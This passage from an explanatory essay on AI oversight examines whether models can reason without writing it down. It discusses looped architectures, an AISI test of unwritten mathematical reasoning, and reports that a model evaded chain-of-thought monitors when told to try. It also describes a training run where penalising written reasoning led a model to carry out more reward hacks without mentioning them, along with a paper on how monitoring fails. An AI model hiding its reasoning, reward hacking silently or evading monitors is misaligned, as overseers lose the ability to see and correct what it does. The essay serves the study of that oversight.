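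In the example above, doubling the depth to 200 layers would cut the number of passes from ten to five, so the model would still have to write, but less often. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, argues that repeating layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model may also need fewer written steps. So the number of loops matters more than whether a model loops at all.

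How much a model can do without writing also depends on more than its depth. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong students an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). If Pachocki's figure is right, a doubling of depth can't easily explain such a jump, and much of it probably comes from what training taught the model to do within each pass. Astra differs from its predecessors in too many ways for this test to separate the effects of depth and training.

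*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), AISI's December assessment, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Astra after its own tests showed that the model could evade chain-of-thought monitors when told to try. But OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. We would expect this limit if harder tasks still require the model to write out its reasoning.

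### When training hides the reasoning

A change in training can also make written reasoning less revealing without a change in architecture. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning.

The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The figures come from the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

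If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of hacks, then 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The model seems to have written much less about each hack, as well as leaving more of them unmentioned. Someone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that hacking had more than halved.

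In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model got better at finding shortcuts. Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

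The two reasons for writing also suggest that a penalty should remove easy hacks from the written reasoning first, because the model can carry them out without writing anything. A hack that takes long reasoning should stay visible for longer, or the model should stop using it because it can no longer work it out. One could check this by sorting the hacks by how often the model managed them with no written reasoning.

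*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes three ways monitoring can fail: the text omits the relevant information, the text includes it in a form that is hard to understand, or the text states it clearly and the monitor still gets it wrong. A silent hack is the first kind, so a better monitor can't fix it by reading the same text more carefully. The paper also shows that training with an objective that rewards informative reasoning made models easier to monitor, including some whose reasoning had already become less informative. It is unclear whether this improvement would last through further training or hold against a model trying to evade its monitor.

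### Do findings from small tasks scale?

Most of the evidence about how agents solve tasks comes from small networks that perform a single task. A large language model performs a huge number of tasks, and may solve the same problem differently depending on how someone asks. Finding a clean counter or ring of states in a network of 128 units doesn't guarantee that a model with billions of weights contains anything as simple. Another reason for caution, given by Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, is that simple games allow only one way to earn a high score, so we can already infer from the score what the agent can do, whereas complex tasks allow many strategies.

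Small tasks can show that agents with the same score can learn different solutions, even if they can't show which differences will appear in larger models. Turner and colleagues found several solutions in a network with two units and four weights, and the 2019 timing task allowed at least two.

Some findings are limits that follow from how information flows through a network, so they hold at any size. A feedforward controller can't distinguish two identical observations, however many units it has, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do an unlimited number of dependent steps without writing out intermediate steps. Other findings are about which solution training tends to reach, such as the tendency of LSTMs to wait before checking the oven in Chronocooked. These depend on the task, the learning algorithm and the initial weights, so researchers would have to measure them again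 in a larger model.

A limit that holds for models of every size can still protect us from less as models get larger. The AISI result suggests that models can now do far more useful work in a single pass, so fewer dangerous tasks may require them to write out their reasoning.

### The cost of a legible architecture

If written reasoning is easier to oversee, developers could choose architectures that must reason in writing. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry only about 17 bits of information, while a hidden state can hold thousands of numbers. Writing also takes time, because every token requires another pass through the network. 吕 notes that internal loops can improve performance in areas such as mathematics and programming while lowering costs.

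The 2019 agents show a similar trade-off on a tiny scale. The LSTM agent kept time more accurately, but an observer can follow the feedforward agent's timing just by watching its gaze.

A company that gives up loops for safety may lose ground to one that doesn't. Pachocki said he didn't want inaccurate reports about what competitors are doing to set off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers measure how easy each model is to monitor, consider this when deciding whether to train or release it, and publish their reasons if they go ahead with a design that can't be monitored in this way. They don't propose a ban on such architectures, and they accept that a small loss of monitorability could be worthwhile if it made a model much better aligned.

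Measuring the effect of loops directly would make these decisions easier. A developer could train two versions of a model, one with loops and one with extra ordinary layers, until they perform equally well when written reasoning is allowed. Giving both the AISI test without written reasoning would then show how much extra hidden reasoning the loops make possible. If both did equally well on that test, avoiding loops would offer little protection, and the developer would do better to work on the training conditions that affect what a model writes.
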